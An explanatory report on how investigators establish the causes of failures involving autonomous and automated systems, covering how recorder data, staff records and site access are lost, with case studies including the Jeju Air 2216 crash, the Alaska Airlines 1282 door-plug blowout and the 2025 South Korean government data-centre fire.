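# Finding the cause after an autonomous system fails: how evidence is lost and how investigators reconstruct events from partial records

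## What investigators need to establish after an autonomous system fails

Accident investigators try to find out what happened in a serious failure and why. This is harder when an autonomous system fails, meaning a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An automated system only follows fixed rules. After a failure, investigators often lose the data, the records of who was present and access to the site at the same time. The cause can stay unknown for days or months, and sometimes it is never found.

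Finding the cause can be slow even when the manufacturer has the evidence. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics builds for the U.S. Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff from the company's own airport in California. Nobody was injured. The company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), published the same day, said it was premature to speculate. Forty-five days later, its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

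The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz wrote in *On War* (1832) that a fog of uncertainty surrounds three quarters of the things on which action in war depends. Later writers turned this image into the phrase "fog of war", which he never used. People now also use the phrase for the early period after an accident, when reports are incomplete, contradictory and may be wrong.

### Three questions that take different amounts of time

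Investigators have to establish what happened, how the system produced it, and why it was able to. They first need the sequence of events. They then need to find the mechanism inside the machine, such as the sensor reading or calculation that led to a fatal command. Finally, they need to explain what let that mechanism exist and go uncaught, such as a test nobody ran or a supervisor who had too little time to step in. Contributing factors make up much of this explanation. These are events or conditions without which the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less severe.

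What happened, how it happened and why can have very different answers, as they did when a test car under computer control killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, summarises the findings that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published in 2019. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit a woman crossing the road. The driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The causes extended beyond the car to the company operating it, which had switched off the vehicle's factory-fitted emergency braking and stopped putting a second operator in the car. The remaining operator was distracted by a phone, and managers who could have reviewed operators' behaviour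 afterwards rarely did.

Investigators usually establish the sequence of events first, because outsiders can often see much of it on video or radar. Finding the mechanism of the failure requires access to the machine and often testing. Explaining why the mechanism went uncaught requires documents and interviews from organisations that have reason to be careful about what they hand over. In the General Atomics case, the public had the bare outline on the first day and the mechanism after 45 days. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* then added that the fault came from a newly designed autopilot. The company did not explain in its May statement how the miscalculation had got past testing.

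To repair a system, engineers only need to know how it failed. General Atomics changed the software and resumed flying, which deals with that particular miscalculation. But whatever let that error through could let another through, so it is useful to find out why it got through even after the system is working again. Investigators may also know the sequence of events long before they publish anything, so for any accident it helps to separate the date of the event, the date by which investigators knew the sequence, and the date on which someone published a cause.

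### Data, people and the physical site

In a field investigation, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) may visit the scene, interview witnesses, review documents and procedures, examine wreckage and analyse recorded data (*July Bulletin 7/2024*, 2024). The evidence can come from the site, from people and their records, and from the data.

Investigators can draw on logs, which are time-stamped records that a system writes of its own states, inputs and actions. A recorder is a device built to keep logs through a crash, such as an aircraft's flight data recorder or cockpit voice recorder. Telemetry consists of measurements that a system sends to a distant receiver while it runs, so the data already sent can survive even if the system is destroyed. The level of detail varies widely. According to Arnold and Perren, the event data recorder in a car's airbag unit saves at least the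 five seconds before a collision, with several readings a second of speed, braking and steering. The tracking devices that companies fit to their vans typically send only an occasional position and speed, plus an alert when the driving changes sharply.

Data gives timing and internal detail that no witness could supply, but a log holds only what the system registered, which may differ from what was there. If a sensor misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't appear in the log. Arnold and Perren therefore want investigators to compare the objects that an automated vehicle detected, including their positions and directions of travel, with evidence from the scene, witnesses and security cameras.

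People can explain what they expected the system to do, what instructions they had and whether anyone had noticed the fault before. Some of this also appears in duty rosters, maintenance entries, test plans and messages written before the accident, when nobody yet had a reason to distort the account. In the Arizona case, managers seldom checked on their operators, which no sensor in the car could have shown.

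Physical evidence at the site gives investigators a check that is independent of the software. If a car skids to a halt over a distance *d* on a level road with a coefficient of friction *μ*, its speed at the start of the skid was about √(2*μgd*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With 20 metres of tyre marks and a coefficient of 0.7, that speed is roughly 60 kilometres per hour. If the log records 40 at that moment, either the log or the estimate is wrong. Wreckage can also show whether a part broke before the impact or because of it. The site cannot show why a computer gave a particular command.

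### What an autonomous system adds

After an autonomous system fails, there may be no crew to interview. A surviving pilot can describe what they saw and what they were trying to do, and a cockpit voice recorder may preserve some of this if the pilot dies. For an autonomous system, the nearest equivalent is the state of the software, meaning the values the program held in memory at each moment, the version of the code and the settings in force. Logs seldom capture all of this. Updates also change how an automated vehicle behaves after it has been approved, and Arnold and Perren point out that the manufacturer may already have corrected the cause of an accident in a later version. Investigators who test the current software could then find nothing wrong.

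More organisations also hold the evidence. Some of it may be in the wreck and some on remote servers, which a cloud provider may run for the operator or the manufacturer. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computer systems, may leave no wreck, in which case investigators depend almost entirely on records held by other companies. Even when investigators have a storage device, often only the manufacturer can read its contents. Arnold and Perren estimated that investigators could obtain recorder data from about 15 to 20 per cent of vehicles on British roads in 2022, and expected the share to rise quickly. A more basic obstacle, they write, is that police often do not know which data a manufacturer holds, and so do not ask for it.

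This puts the manufacturer in an awkward position, because it is best able to interpret the data but its product is under suspicion. Arnold and Perren's partly technical proposal includes a standard data format and safeguards that would let investigators prove that nobody had altered the data before they secured it.

### Who investigates, and why safety boards do not assign blame

Several bodies may investigate one accident, each for its own purpose. A safety investigation aims to prevent a recurrence. In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for these investigations. Its *Annex 13* (2024) makes the country where the accident happened responsible for the investigation and requires that country to have an investigation authority, such as the AAIB or the NTSB, that is independent of its aviation regulator. The countries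 where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative, and the manufacturer's specialists may join as advisers. They get full access to the relevant evidence, but they work under the control of the investigator-in-charge and may not disclose findings without consent.

The treaty behind Annex 13 covers only civil aircraft, and armed forces generally investigate their own accidents. After an OA-1K Skyraider II, a crewed U.S. Air Force aircraft, crashed on 23 October 2025, an Accident Investigation Board concluded that a trainee pilot had shut off the fuel by mistake. The board listed an overloaded pilot and poor communication among the contributing factors in its report, which the Air Force released eight months after the crash (D'Urso, 2026, *Pilot's Accidental Fuel Shutoff Caused OA-1K Skyraider II Crash*).

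Police look for crimes, and Arnold and Perren explain that in Britain they end their inquiry into a road collision once they have established a criminal case and do not publish the final report. Regulators have the narrower task of determining whether the product or its operator broke the conditions of its approval, and they can impose penalties. For automated vehicles, Arnold and Perren proposed running three inquiries side by side. Police would deal with any human drivers, a regulator would deal with the vehicle's approval, and an independent authority would look for lessons. They wanted that authority to examine every police-reported collision at first, because there would be too few for statistics to reveal a pattern. Even in the regulator's inquiry, they expected the manufacturer to carry out most of the investigation into causes.

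Companies also investigate their own failures, alone or with a customer, as General Atomics did with the Air Force. They are likely to be the quickest because they hold the data and know the design. But when a company announces a cause in a press release, it is hard for anyone else to check unless the company also releases the data.

Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and requires it to be separate from any proceedings that apportion blame or liability. This separation matters because people who expect their statements to be used in court may refuse to talk, leaving later investigations with less evidence. ICAO therefore bars the investigating country from releasing witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and certain other records for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure outweighs the likely harm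 to this and future investigations. If a court requests a record, the authority must be satisfied that the proceedings cannot settle some material fact without it before weighing the request.

This protection means that prosecutors and bereaved families may have to rebuild from other sources what safety investigators already know. The case for a blame-free inquiry looks about as strong for an autonomous system as it does for pilots, because the system's engineers and their employer may well fear prosecution, and they hold most of the evidence. Arnold and Perren expect such an approach to encourage cooperation. However, some other body then has to hold the company to account, particularly where there was no driver to prosecute.

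### The timetable in civil aviation

Annex 13 also sets deadlines. Some are standards, which a country must follow unless it notifies ICAO that it cannot. Others are recommendations, which it should try to follow.

| When | What the investigating country does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days of the accident | Sends a preliminary report to the other countries involved and to ICAO, if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kg | Standard |
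| Within 30 days of the accident | Publishes a preliminary report, if the accident draws heightened public attention | Recommendation |
| Before the final report | Sends a draft to the countries involved, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 on request | Standard |
| As soon as possible, and within 12 months if possible | Publishes the final report | Standard |
| On each anniversary, if the final report is late | Publishes an interim statement on progress and safety issues | Standard |

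A preliminary report is an early official statement of established facts, normally without a finding on cause. The 30-day duty is to send it to other governments, and the country in charge may keep it confidential, according to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Qatar's investigators, QAAI, state in one preliminary report that it contains no analysis or findings. In the AAIS's *Preliminary Accident Investigation Report № AIFN/0014/2024* (2024), investigators in the United Arab Emirates warn that later reports may alter even the factual information if new evidence appears.

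The 12-month target applies only "if possible", and some investigations never produce a final report. ICAO acknowledged in March 2026 that countries had stopped some inquiries or handed them over entirely to other organisations, and that recent accidents linked to suspected deliberate interference had raised doubts about independence. Its amended rules, which apply from 23 November 2028, come with guidance for countries with a conflict of interest, which may delegate the investigation to another country or invite outside observers. ICAO also requires the country that conducted an investigation to reopen it if new and significant evidence becomes available after it closes.

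Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has applied to remotely piloted aircraft that hold an ICAO-standard certificate or fly under an equivalent operator authorisation. Investigators now also have a right of access to the remote pilot station, the data link and any associated recordings. ICAO defines these aircraft as ones piloted from a remote station, so a civil aircraft that flies itself, with no remote pilot, appears to fall outside the obligation to investigate. Any country may still choose to investigate a crash of such an aircraft.

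## How recorded data is lost

Even when investigators have the right to examine recordings, the recordings may be incomplete. A crash can destroy data, but data can also be lost from storage devices that survive intact. Investigators need to work out why data is missing. A gap caused by a power failure in flight is a clue to the accident, but a gap can also occur because someone left the power on in the hangar and the recorder overwrote the flight data.

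### Records that stop too early

Most recorders get their power from the machine they record, so a fault that cuts the power also ends the record, sometimes minutes before the crash. All the channels then stop at the same moment, often on normal-looking values, while radar or a bystander's video shows the machine still moving afterward. When the crash itself stops the recorder, the last readings usually include the start of the impact, such as a spike in acceleration.

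Data can also be lost on its way to storage. Writing to a disk or flash chip is slow, so computers collect new entries in a cache, a small area of fast memory, and write them out in batches. If the power fails, any entries still in the cache are lost. A car that writes its log every five seconds can lose up to five seconds of data, in which it travels 69 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. The last entry may break off halfway, or files from the same computer may end at slightly different times because the computer wrote each one on its own schedule.

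Telemetry depends on a radio link, which can drop when an aircraft banks and its body blocks the antenna. Many systems number their messages, so a jump from message 4,120 to message 4,175 means 54 are missing. If the aircraft's onboard log covers the same period without a break, the link failed and the aircraft's computer kept working.

Data can also be lost when a link works perfectly but is too slow to carry all of it. A machine that produces 20 megabytes of data a second would need a link of 160 megabits per second to send everything. Over a link of one megabit per second it could send about 0.6 per cent, so its designers have to choose in advance which values to send. Investigators then receive a continuous record that lacks most of the detail. Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, sent short maintenance messages by satellite but not its full flight data.

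### Records that disappear afterwards

Volatile memory loses its contents when the system loses power or restarts. Restarting is often the quickest way to get a failed machine working again, but it can erase the only evidence of why the machine failed. The same problem arose after a signalling failure on the Cambrian line in Wales in 2017. After a restart, the surviving log begins with start-up messages, running counters are back at zero, and the clock may show a factory date until it receives the correct time. Investigators have to establish whether the restart came before the accident, and so may be part of the cause, or came afterwards, probably because somebody was trying to help.

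A ring buffer destroys evidence without any fault at all. It has a fixed size, and once it is full the newest data overwrites the oldest. The period it covers is its capacity divided by the rate at which data arrives. For 64 gigabytes filled at 20 megabytes a second, that is:

64,000 MB ÷ 20 MB/s = 3,200 seconds, or about 53 minutes

If the machine stays on for an hour after an accident, it overwrites its recording of the accident and of the first six minutes and 40 seconds afterward. To save the preceding ten minutes, someone has to stop the recording within about 43 minutes of the accident. This happens even if the machine is standing still, because its cameras keep filling the buffer with pictures of the same scene. The file that investigators recover looks intact and has no gaps, but it starts too late.

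### Data that never existed

Some devices save data only when a measurement crosses a threshold. U.S. rules set the trigger for a car's event data recorder at a change in speed of 8 kilometres per hour within 0.15 seconds. A collision with another car usually reaches that threshold, but one with a pedestrian may not. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kilograms hits a person weighing 75 kilograms at 40 kilometres per hour and carries them along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by only 40 × 75 ÷ 1,875, or 1.6 kilometres per hour. Unless the manufacturer has added another trigger, the recorder may save nothing. Investigators may then find that a visibly damaged car has an empty memory or only a record of an earlier bump.

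The sampling rate, or how often the system takes a reading, limits what a log can show. A system that takes one reading a second has a one-in-five chance of catching a fault that lasts 0.2 seconds. Low rates can also produce false patterns. A system has to sample a vibration more than twice per cycle to reproduce it. If it samples a vibration of nine cycles a second only ten times a second, the log shows a slower oscillation of one cycle a second. Signs of a low rate include a jump between neighbouring readings that the machine could not physically have made, and a slow oscillation that nobody on board or nearby noticed.

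The hardest gap to recognise is a variable nobody chose to log. The record has no break, but two or more explanations fit it equally well. A log may contain every braking command without identifying which part of the program triggered it. If a drone's learned model changes in flight, investigators may have all the commands but not the version of the model that produced them. Repairing the storage device will not recover data that was never recorded, so investigators have to look for it elsewhere or try to recreate it by testing.

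### Jeju Air 2216 and the missing four minutes

On 29 December 2024, a Boeing 737-800 operated by the South Korean airline Jeju Air hit birds while trying to land at Muan airport. The pilots broke off the approach, turned back and landed the aircraft on its belly. It slid off the end of the runway into an embankment that held navigation antennas, and 179 of the 181 people on board died.

Both recorders stopped at 08:58:50, when the aircraft was at 498 feet, according to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025). The crew made a distress call six seconds later. The impact came at 09:02:57, so the last four minutes and seven seconds before it are missing from both recordings.

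A loss of electrical power is the most likely reason that the last four minutes of cockpit voice and flight data are missing from the Jeju crash. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* pointed out that the aircraft's ADS-B transmitter, which broadcasts its position by radio, went silent at the same time as the two recorders. Three separate devices are unlikely to have broken independently at once.

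Part of the electrical explanation emerged in July 2025. Yoon and Walker reported in *Did pilots shut down wrong engine before deadly Korean plane crash?* that the recorders stopped five seconds after the pilots shut down the left engine. Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025) cited an unpublished update from the investigators that put the shutdown 19 seconds after the bird strike. These intervals put the bird strike at about 08:58:26 and the shutdown at about 08:58:45. Each engine on a 737 drives a generator, and the shutdown reportedly disabled the one that supplied the flight instruments and recorders, according to Gulf News' *South Korea's deadly Jeju Air crash*.

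That does not fully explain the failure, because the right engine was still running, and on a 737 one engine's generator can normally supply both sides of the electrical system. Either the right generator had also stopped supplying power, or its power did not reach the equipment on the other side. The investigators have not publicly said which, and Yoon and Walker listed the state of the backup generator among the open questions.

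The investigators still had both recordings up to the cut, including the bird strike and the engine shutdown. They also had security camera footage of the aircraft close to a flock of birds. They found feathers and blood in both engines, which a laboratory traced to Baikal teals, a kind of duck. The board also planned to analyse air traffic control data. Specialists who examined the engines in May 2025 found no defects apart from the bird and crash damage. A source told Reuters that the voice recorder, computer data and a switch from the wreckage gave "clear evidence" that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine.

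This evidence shows much more about what the pilots did than about why they did it. The voice recording may contain some of their reasons for choosing the left engine, since they made that choice before the power failed. It cannot show why they did not lower the landing gear by hand, because they would have done that during the missing four minutes. Even the condition of the right engine is disputed. Investigators said in their update that it was producing enough power for flight, while U.S. experts who spoke to Yoon and Walker thought it might have given some thrust but not enough.

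As of early December 2026, almost two years after the crash, the board had not published a cause. In January 2025 it set out the sequence of events up to the power loss, and that July it briefed families on the engine shutdown. It withheld the July update because relatives objected that it seemed to blame the pilots without exploring other factors. Asia News Network's *One year after Jeju Air disaster, families still wait for answers* reported that officials also called off an announcement in December 2025 after families complained that they could not question the findings. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the board was also not planning to issue the statement that Annex 13 requires on the first anniversary, because lawmakers were about to change its membership and oversight.

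The board had planned to publish its final report in June 2026. By July it answered to the prime minister's office instead of the transport ministry, and its new chair promised to speed up the inquiry, according to 정 (2026) in *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*. By late August, police had put 74 people under criminal investigation and were waiting for the board's findings, according to 임 (2026) in *불리한 규정 빼고 "규정 맞다"…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치*. In October, a new search of the embankment recovered another 62.1 kilograms of wreckage, as 이 (2026) reported in *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습*. Missing data may explain some of the delay, but the dispute over who should control the inquiry has clearly contributed too.

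### Alaska Airlines 1282 and the 25-hour rules

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The crew returned to the airport with everyone alive. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time, so it recorded over the whole emergency with sound from the parked aircraft.

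The loss did less harm than the gap in the Jeju Air recordings. The pilots could describe what had happened, and the flight data recorder, which keeps at least 25 hours, still had the data from the flight. Searchers also found the panel. The NTSB stated in its preliminary report of 6 February 2024 that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing before the flight. On 24 June 2025, almost 18 months after the accident, it found that the cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight to make sure that they recorded the removal of parts and put them back correctly.

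The voice recording would have captured how the crew communicated in a suddenly very noisy cockpit, though it could not have shown who left out the bolts. Investigators found the same kinds of data loss at the factory, where Boeing could not find a record of the work on the panel and its security system had already overwritten the video from that period.

Overwritten voice recordings are a common problem. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had overwritten their data, and at least 14 later investigations that the same problem hampered. In some cases, an incident happened on the first leg of a trip and the aircraft flew several more legs before anyone reported it.

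The push for longer recordings began well before the Alaska accident. In July 2017 an Air Canada A320 lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco and descended to 100 feet over aircraft waiting there. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, and the FAA proposed requiring them on new aircraft in December 2023, a month before the Alaska panel blew out. Congress required them by law in May 2024, including on existing airliners, which the FAA's proposal had left out.

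The U.S. dates below come from the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice issued in August 2026. They apply only to aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. The European date comes from the FAA's rule.

| Aircraft | When a 25-hour recorder is compulsory |
|---|---|
| Europe: over 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |
| U.S.: flown by scheduled airlines, or airliner types with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
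| U.S.: other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| U.S.: other aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| U.S.: existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

ICAO adopted a standard similar to Europe's in 2016. The Alaska aircraft was only a few months old and weighed far more than 27,000 kilograms, so a European airline would have needed a 25-hour recorder on it, but US rules still required only two hours of recording.

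Even a 25-hour recorder may overwrite an event before anyone realises that the recording matters and preserves it. The airline took 46 hours to notify the NTSB about the San Francisco incident, and in a 2013 case in Austin, Texas, the delay was four days. A voice recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power, so a 25-hour recorder would lose the event within 46 hours if the aircraft had power for a little more than half that time, which is quite possible for a busy airliner.

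### What each remedy can save

Giving recorders their own power supply most directly addresses the data loss in the Jeju Air crash. The FAA notes that the latest voice recorders include a battery, so they can keep recording until the end of the flight after the electrical system fails. U.S. rules have required about ten minutes of backup power for the voice recorder and its cockpit microphone on newly built airliners since April 2010. The Jeju Air aircraft dated from 2009, and ten minutes of backup power would have covered the four minutes missing from its voice recording. Flight data is harder to protect, because a battery in the recorder is of little use if the sensors and computers that supply the readings have no power.

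Longer recording would have saved the Alaska conversation but none of the missing Jeju Air data. For new aircraft, the FAA puts the extra cost at no more than $5,209 per recorder and $69.7 million in total over 20 years, with future costs discounted at 7 per cent a year. The U.S. transport department values preventing a death at $13.7 million, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented about five deaths. The FAA could not estimate how many it will prevent, because a recording saves lives only if investigators learn something from it and someone acts on what they learn.

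Replacing recorders in existing aircraft costs more. The FAA estimated the cost at about $582 million, or $25,000 for each of 23,273 aircraft, and left replacement out of its own rule partly because of the expense. The NTSB and the recorder manufacturer L3Harris objected that the FAA had counted too many aircraft. The NTSB put the number at 13,500, which would reduce the cost to about $338 million at the same price per aircraft. The FAA replied that the NTSB's count left out some small aircraft and freighters that also need recorders. Congress has settled the question for airliners by setting the 2030 deadline.

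Pilots and their unions raised privacy objections, and 37 of the 114 submissions on the proposal dealt with privacy. They feared leaks, disciplinary action, prosecution, and scrutiny of earlier flights unrelated to an accident. Some also argued that pilots who worry about being misunderstood will speak less freely, which could make flying less safe. The FAA replied that it is not allowed to use the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's licence, and that it knew of no case of misusing one.

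That addresses the concern about the regulator but not the one about employers. The agency acknowledges that it cannot control what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, and it told pilots to raise the matter with the airlines. Restricting airlines' access by law or contract would offer firmer protection. The privacy objection does not seem strong enough to justify a two-hour limit, since the last two hours often include the sensitive conversation after an accident anyway. For a machine without a crew, the privacy concern is about the passengers and passers-by its cameras record.

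Streaming sends data to the ground during the journey, so investigators do not have to find the wreck first. It also protects against overwriting if the receiver stores the data. In the Jeju Air accident, the aircraft's position broadcasts stopped along with its recorders, so a streaming system would probably have failed too unless it had its own power supply. Capacity and cost limit how much a machine can send, particularly one with several cameras. Designers can reduce the load by sending full data only when the system detects something unusual, but this again relies on a trigger that may miss the event. Streaming cockpit audio would also add to the privacy concerns, because more copies would exist outside the aircraft.

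A deployable recorder separates from the aircraft in a crash and floats, carrying a radio beacon. It is most useful over deep water, where finding a sunken recorder can take years. Its release mechanism needs maintenance and could go off by accident. ICAO requires large airliner designs submitted for approval since 2021 to include a way to get recorder data quickly after an accident, and either streaming or a deployable recorder can meet that requirement. A deployable recorder would not have helped in the Jeju Air or Alaska Airlines investigations, because investigators had the recorders from both aircraft and the data was already missing.

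## How staff records and access to the site are lost

When recorded data is missing, investigators depend more on the people involved and on the site. With an autonomous system, the person who knows most may be someone who was not at the site, such as a remote operator, an engineer who installed an update, or a contractor who serviced a sensor the week before. Investigators find these people through staff records.

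| Record | What it can show | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty roster | Who should have been working, and for how long | Nobody corrected it after a late swap |
| Badge log | Who entered which room, and when | Doors unlock in a fire alarm, so people leave without using their badges |
| Training file | Whether someone had learned the task they were doing | The worker's employer holds it, not the site's operator |
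| Shift handover notes | Whether the previous shift had noticed a fault | The only copy was in the control room |
| Contractor list | Which company employed each worker | It stops at the main contractor and leaves out subcontractors |

Organisations tend to keep staff records near the system they concern, so one event can destroy both. Records in another building may still depend on the same network. When someone holds a card to an electronic door, the reader passes the card number to a controller, which checks whether that person may enter and sends a record to a central server. If the server goes down, some controllers stop opening the door, while others keep working from a stored list and hold recent records in a small ring buffer.

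Contractors keep their own personnel and training files, and the operator may know only the firm's name. If that firm has subcontracted the work without permission, it has a reason to hide who did the job.

### The South Korean government data-centre fire

All of these weaknesses mattered in a fire at the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room at its centre in Daejeon. NIRS had ordered the move to get the batteries away from the servers after a fire at a private data centre in 2022. At about 8:15 p.m. a battery sparked and caught fire. According to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by the government's AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), the power to the room stayed on until 11:02 p.m. The centre's remaining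 systems shut down between 2:50 and 6:20 the next morning, and the fire was not out until 6 p.m. that day.

The fire destroyed 96 systems, and BEST Magazine reported that 95 of them had backups. The one without a backup was the G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of civil servants' working files. *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available* (Jeong, 2025) reports that since 2018 the government had required officials to save all their work documents there instead of on their own computers. The Ministry of Personnel Management was affected most because it had told its staff to store documents nowhere else.

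Officials said the G-Drive had no external backup because its storage was "large-capacity, low-performance". Capacity alone is a weak explanation, since 858 terabytes would fit on 43 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. At one gigabyte a second, the first copy would take about ten days, and later backups would need to copy only changed files. Slow storage could make the first copy take much longer, but the drive had been in use for seven years.

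The fire also caused problems in buildings far from Daejeon. On 28 September, nobody could enter Government Complex Seoul with mobile ID, according to a notice at the entrance reported in Financial News' *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025). People may still have been able to get in with a card. With email down, officials switched to private messaging apps, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Anyone who later studies the response may have to ask for messages from personal accounts.

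For almost two weeks the government did not know how many systems had stopped. It first counted 647 and corrected this to 709 on 9 October, after technicians had restored the internal management system that let them count accurately (The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*).

By 30 December, 95 days after the fire, all 709 systems were working again, but the G-Drive's files were gone. The Asia Business Daily's *Fire at National Information Resources Service Paralyzes Systems* described instructions that officials had passed around for finding temporary copies in a hidden folder on their own PCs and renaming them so that they would open. One official had thousands of these files to go through by hand. The personnel ministry also searched emails, printed records and files that staff had saved on their PCs in the previous month. Formally approved documents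 were stored in a separate system, Onnara, which came back into service in early October.

Approved documents are a poor substitute for working files in an investigation. A final safety plan shows what an organisation decided, but investigators may need the drafts to learn whether someone objected and who removed the objection.

### Who was in the server room

The interior ministry and NIRS initially said 13 people were working at the site. Police found the accounts inconsistent and set out to check them against camera footage, work orders and more interviews, according to Batteries News' *Police probe lithium-ion batteries, conflicting accounts in Daejeon data center fire*. No camera directly captured the explosion, but footage of the sparks and smoke just afterwards helped police locate it. The first seven people police questioned all worked for a subcontractor.

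w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that by late October police suspected the main contractors of falsifying employee records to make the subcontractors' workers look like their own staff. A false staff list can do more harm than a missing one, because investigators may not realise they need to look further.

South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its account of the arrangement on 7 September 2026. NIRS had hired two firms jointly. One handed its whole share to the other, which passed its own share to a third firm. That firm gave the battery work to two companies that had no registration for electrical work. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that NIRS had warnings. Nobody from the firm that gave up its share came to any of the ten progress meetings, and in August 2025 the site manager told NIRS that outside workers were coming. NIRS did not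 check who employed them. A former NIRS official told the AI strategy committee that the service had about 300 civil servants and about 1,000 contractor staff, so most of the people investigators might want to interview worked for contractors.

Workers and NIRS officials told police that the sparks appeared about 40 minutes after they had cut the power. The auditors found that the workers had started dismantling the battery racks without fully cutting the power, and presumed that the fire began with sparks between racks 4 and 5. Both accounts could be true if someone had switched off the main supply but left the racks connected, because a charged battery stays live without an outside supply.

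The auditors also looked at how NIRS controlled access. Five months before the fire, an official refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). During the fire, the centre asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs, while NIRS had estimated 59.7 billion won for a narrower set of losses.

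The public knew within days that the fire had started during the battery move, but the auditors' finding on the cause came 346 days after the fire. The criminal case has taken longer. In December 2025 police referred 19 people and four companies to prosecutors, who sent the case back for more work and then took it over. In June 2026 prosecutors were still deciding whether to bring charges (Jeon, 2026, *Prosecutors demand reinvestigation of ex-NIRA chief over fire that crippled government services*).

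### Witnesses who cannot or will not speak

Even with a complete staff list, investigators may be unable to question the people on it. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, the 11 dead included senior members of the drilling crew who had taken part in a critical pressure test that day. Two supervisors on the rig from the oil company BP had also been involved in the test. One refused to testify at the official hearings, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and the other cited illness. Investigators had to rely partly on notes from interviews that BP had conducted. They established that the crew had misread the test, but they had much less evidence of why experienced people had accepted the result.

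A lawyer may be right to advise a client to stay silent, particularly when police are investigating the same accident. Safety investigators can offer some protection for statements, as they do under civil aviation rules, but they usually cannot promise that nobody will prosecute.

Witnesses who do talk may remember things that did not happen, and the wording of a question can contribute to this. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and others how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. A week later they asked whether the students had seen broken glass, which did not appear in the film. In the "smashed" group 32 per cent said yes, compared with 14 per cent of the "hit" group.

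Colleagues can have a similar effect. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair films of the same event from different angles, so that each person saw some details the other could not. After the pairs had talked, 71 per cent of the participants reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner. Matching accounts from workers who have discussed an accident together may therefore be weaker evidence than several independent ones. News coverage adds details in the same way. Stress can distort what people perceive, as when crew members on the warship USS Vincennes reported that an airliner was descending while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

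### Fire and armed conflict

After a fire, investigators may have to wait for engineers to check the structure and for the air to clear. Staff at a Boston data centre could not return until the building was fully ventilated, because it contained hazardous levels of carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide. Investigators thought an electrical event had most likely caused the fire but recorded the cause as undetermined, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cyxtera fire in Boston was caused by electrical fault*.

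Armed conflict adds the risk of another attack. On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the United Arab Emirates, Amazon's cloud division reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres there, creating sparks and fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it. Late the next day, the company said for the first time that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. It also reported structural damage and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* still has its original headline about missiles, followed by an update with Amazon's later account.

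The company's word "objects" was vague, but probably reasonable if it did not yet know what had hit its building or was not ready to say. The cause was identified after a short delay, and lack of access to the equipment was the bigger problem. A customer whose only logs were in one of the affected buildings could not have collected them, even if its contract gave it the right to.

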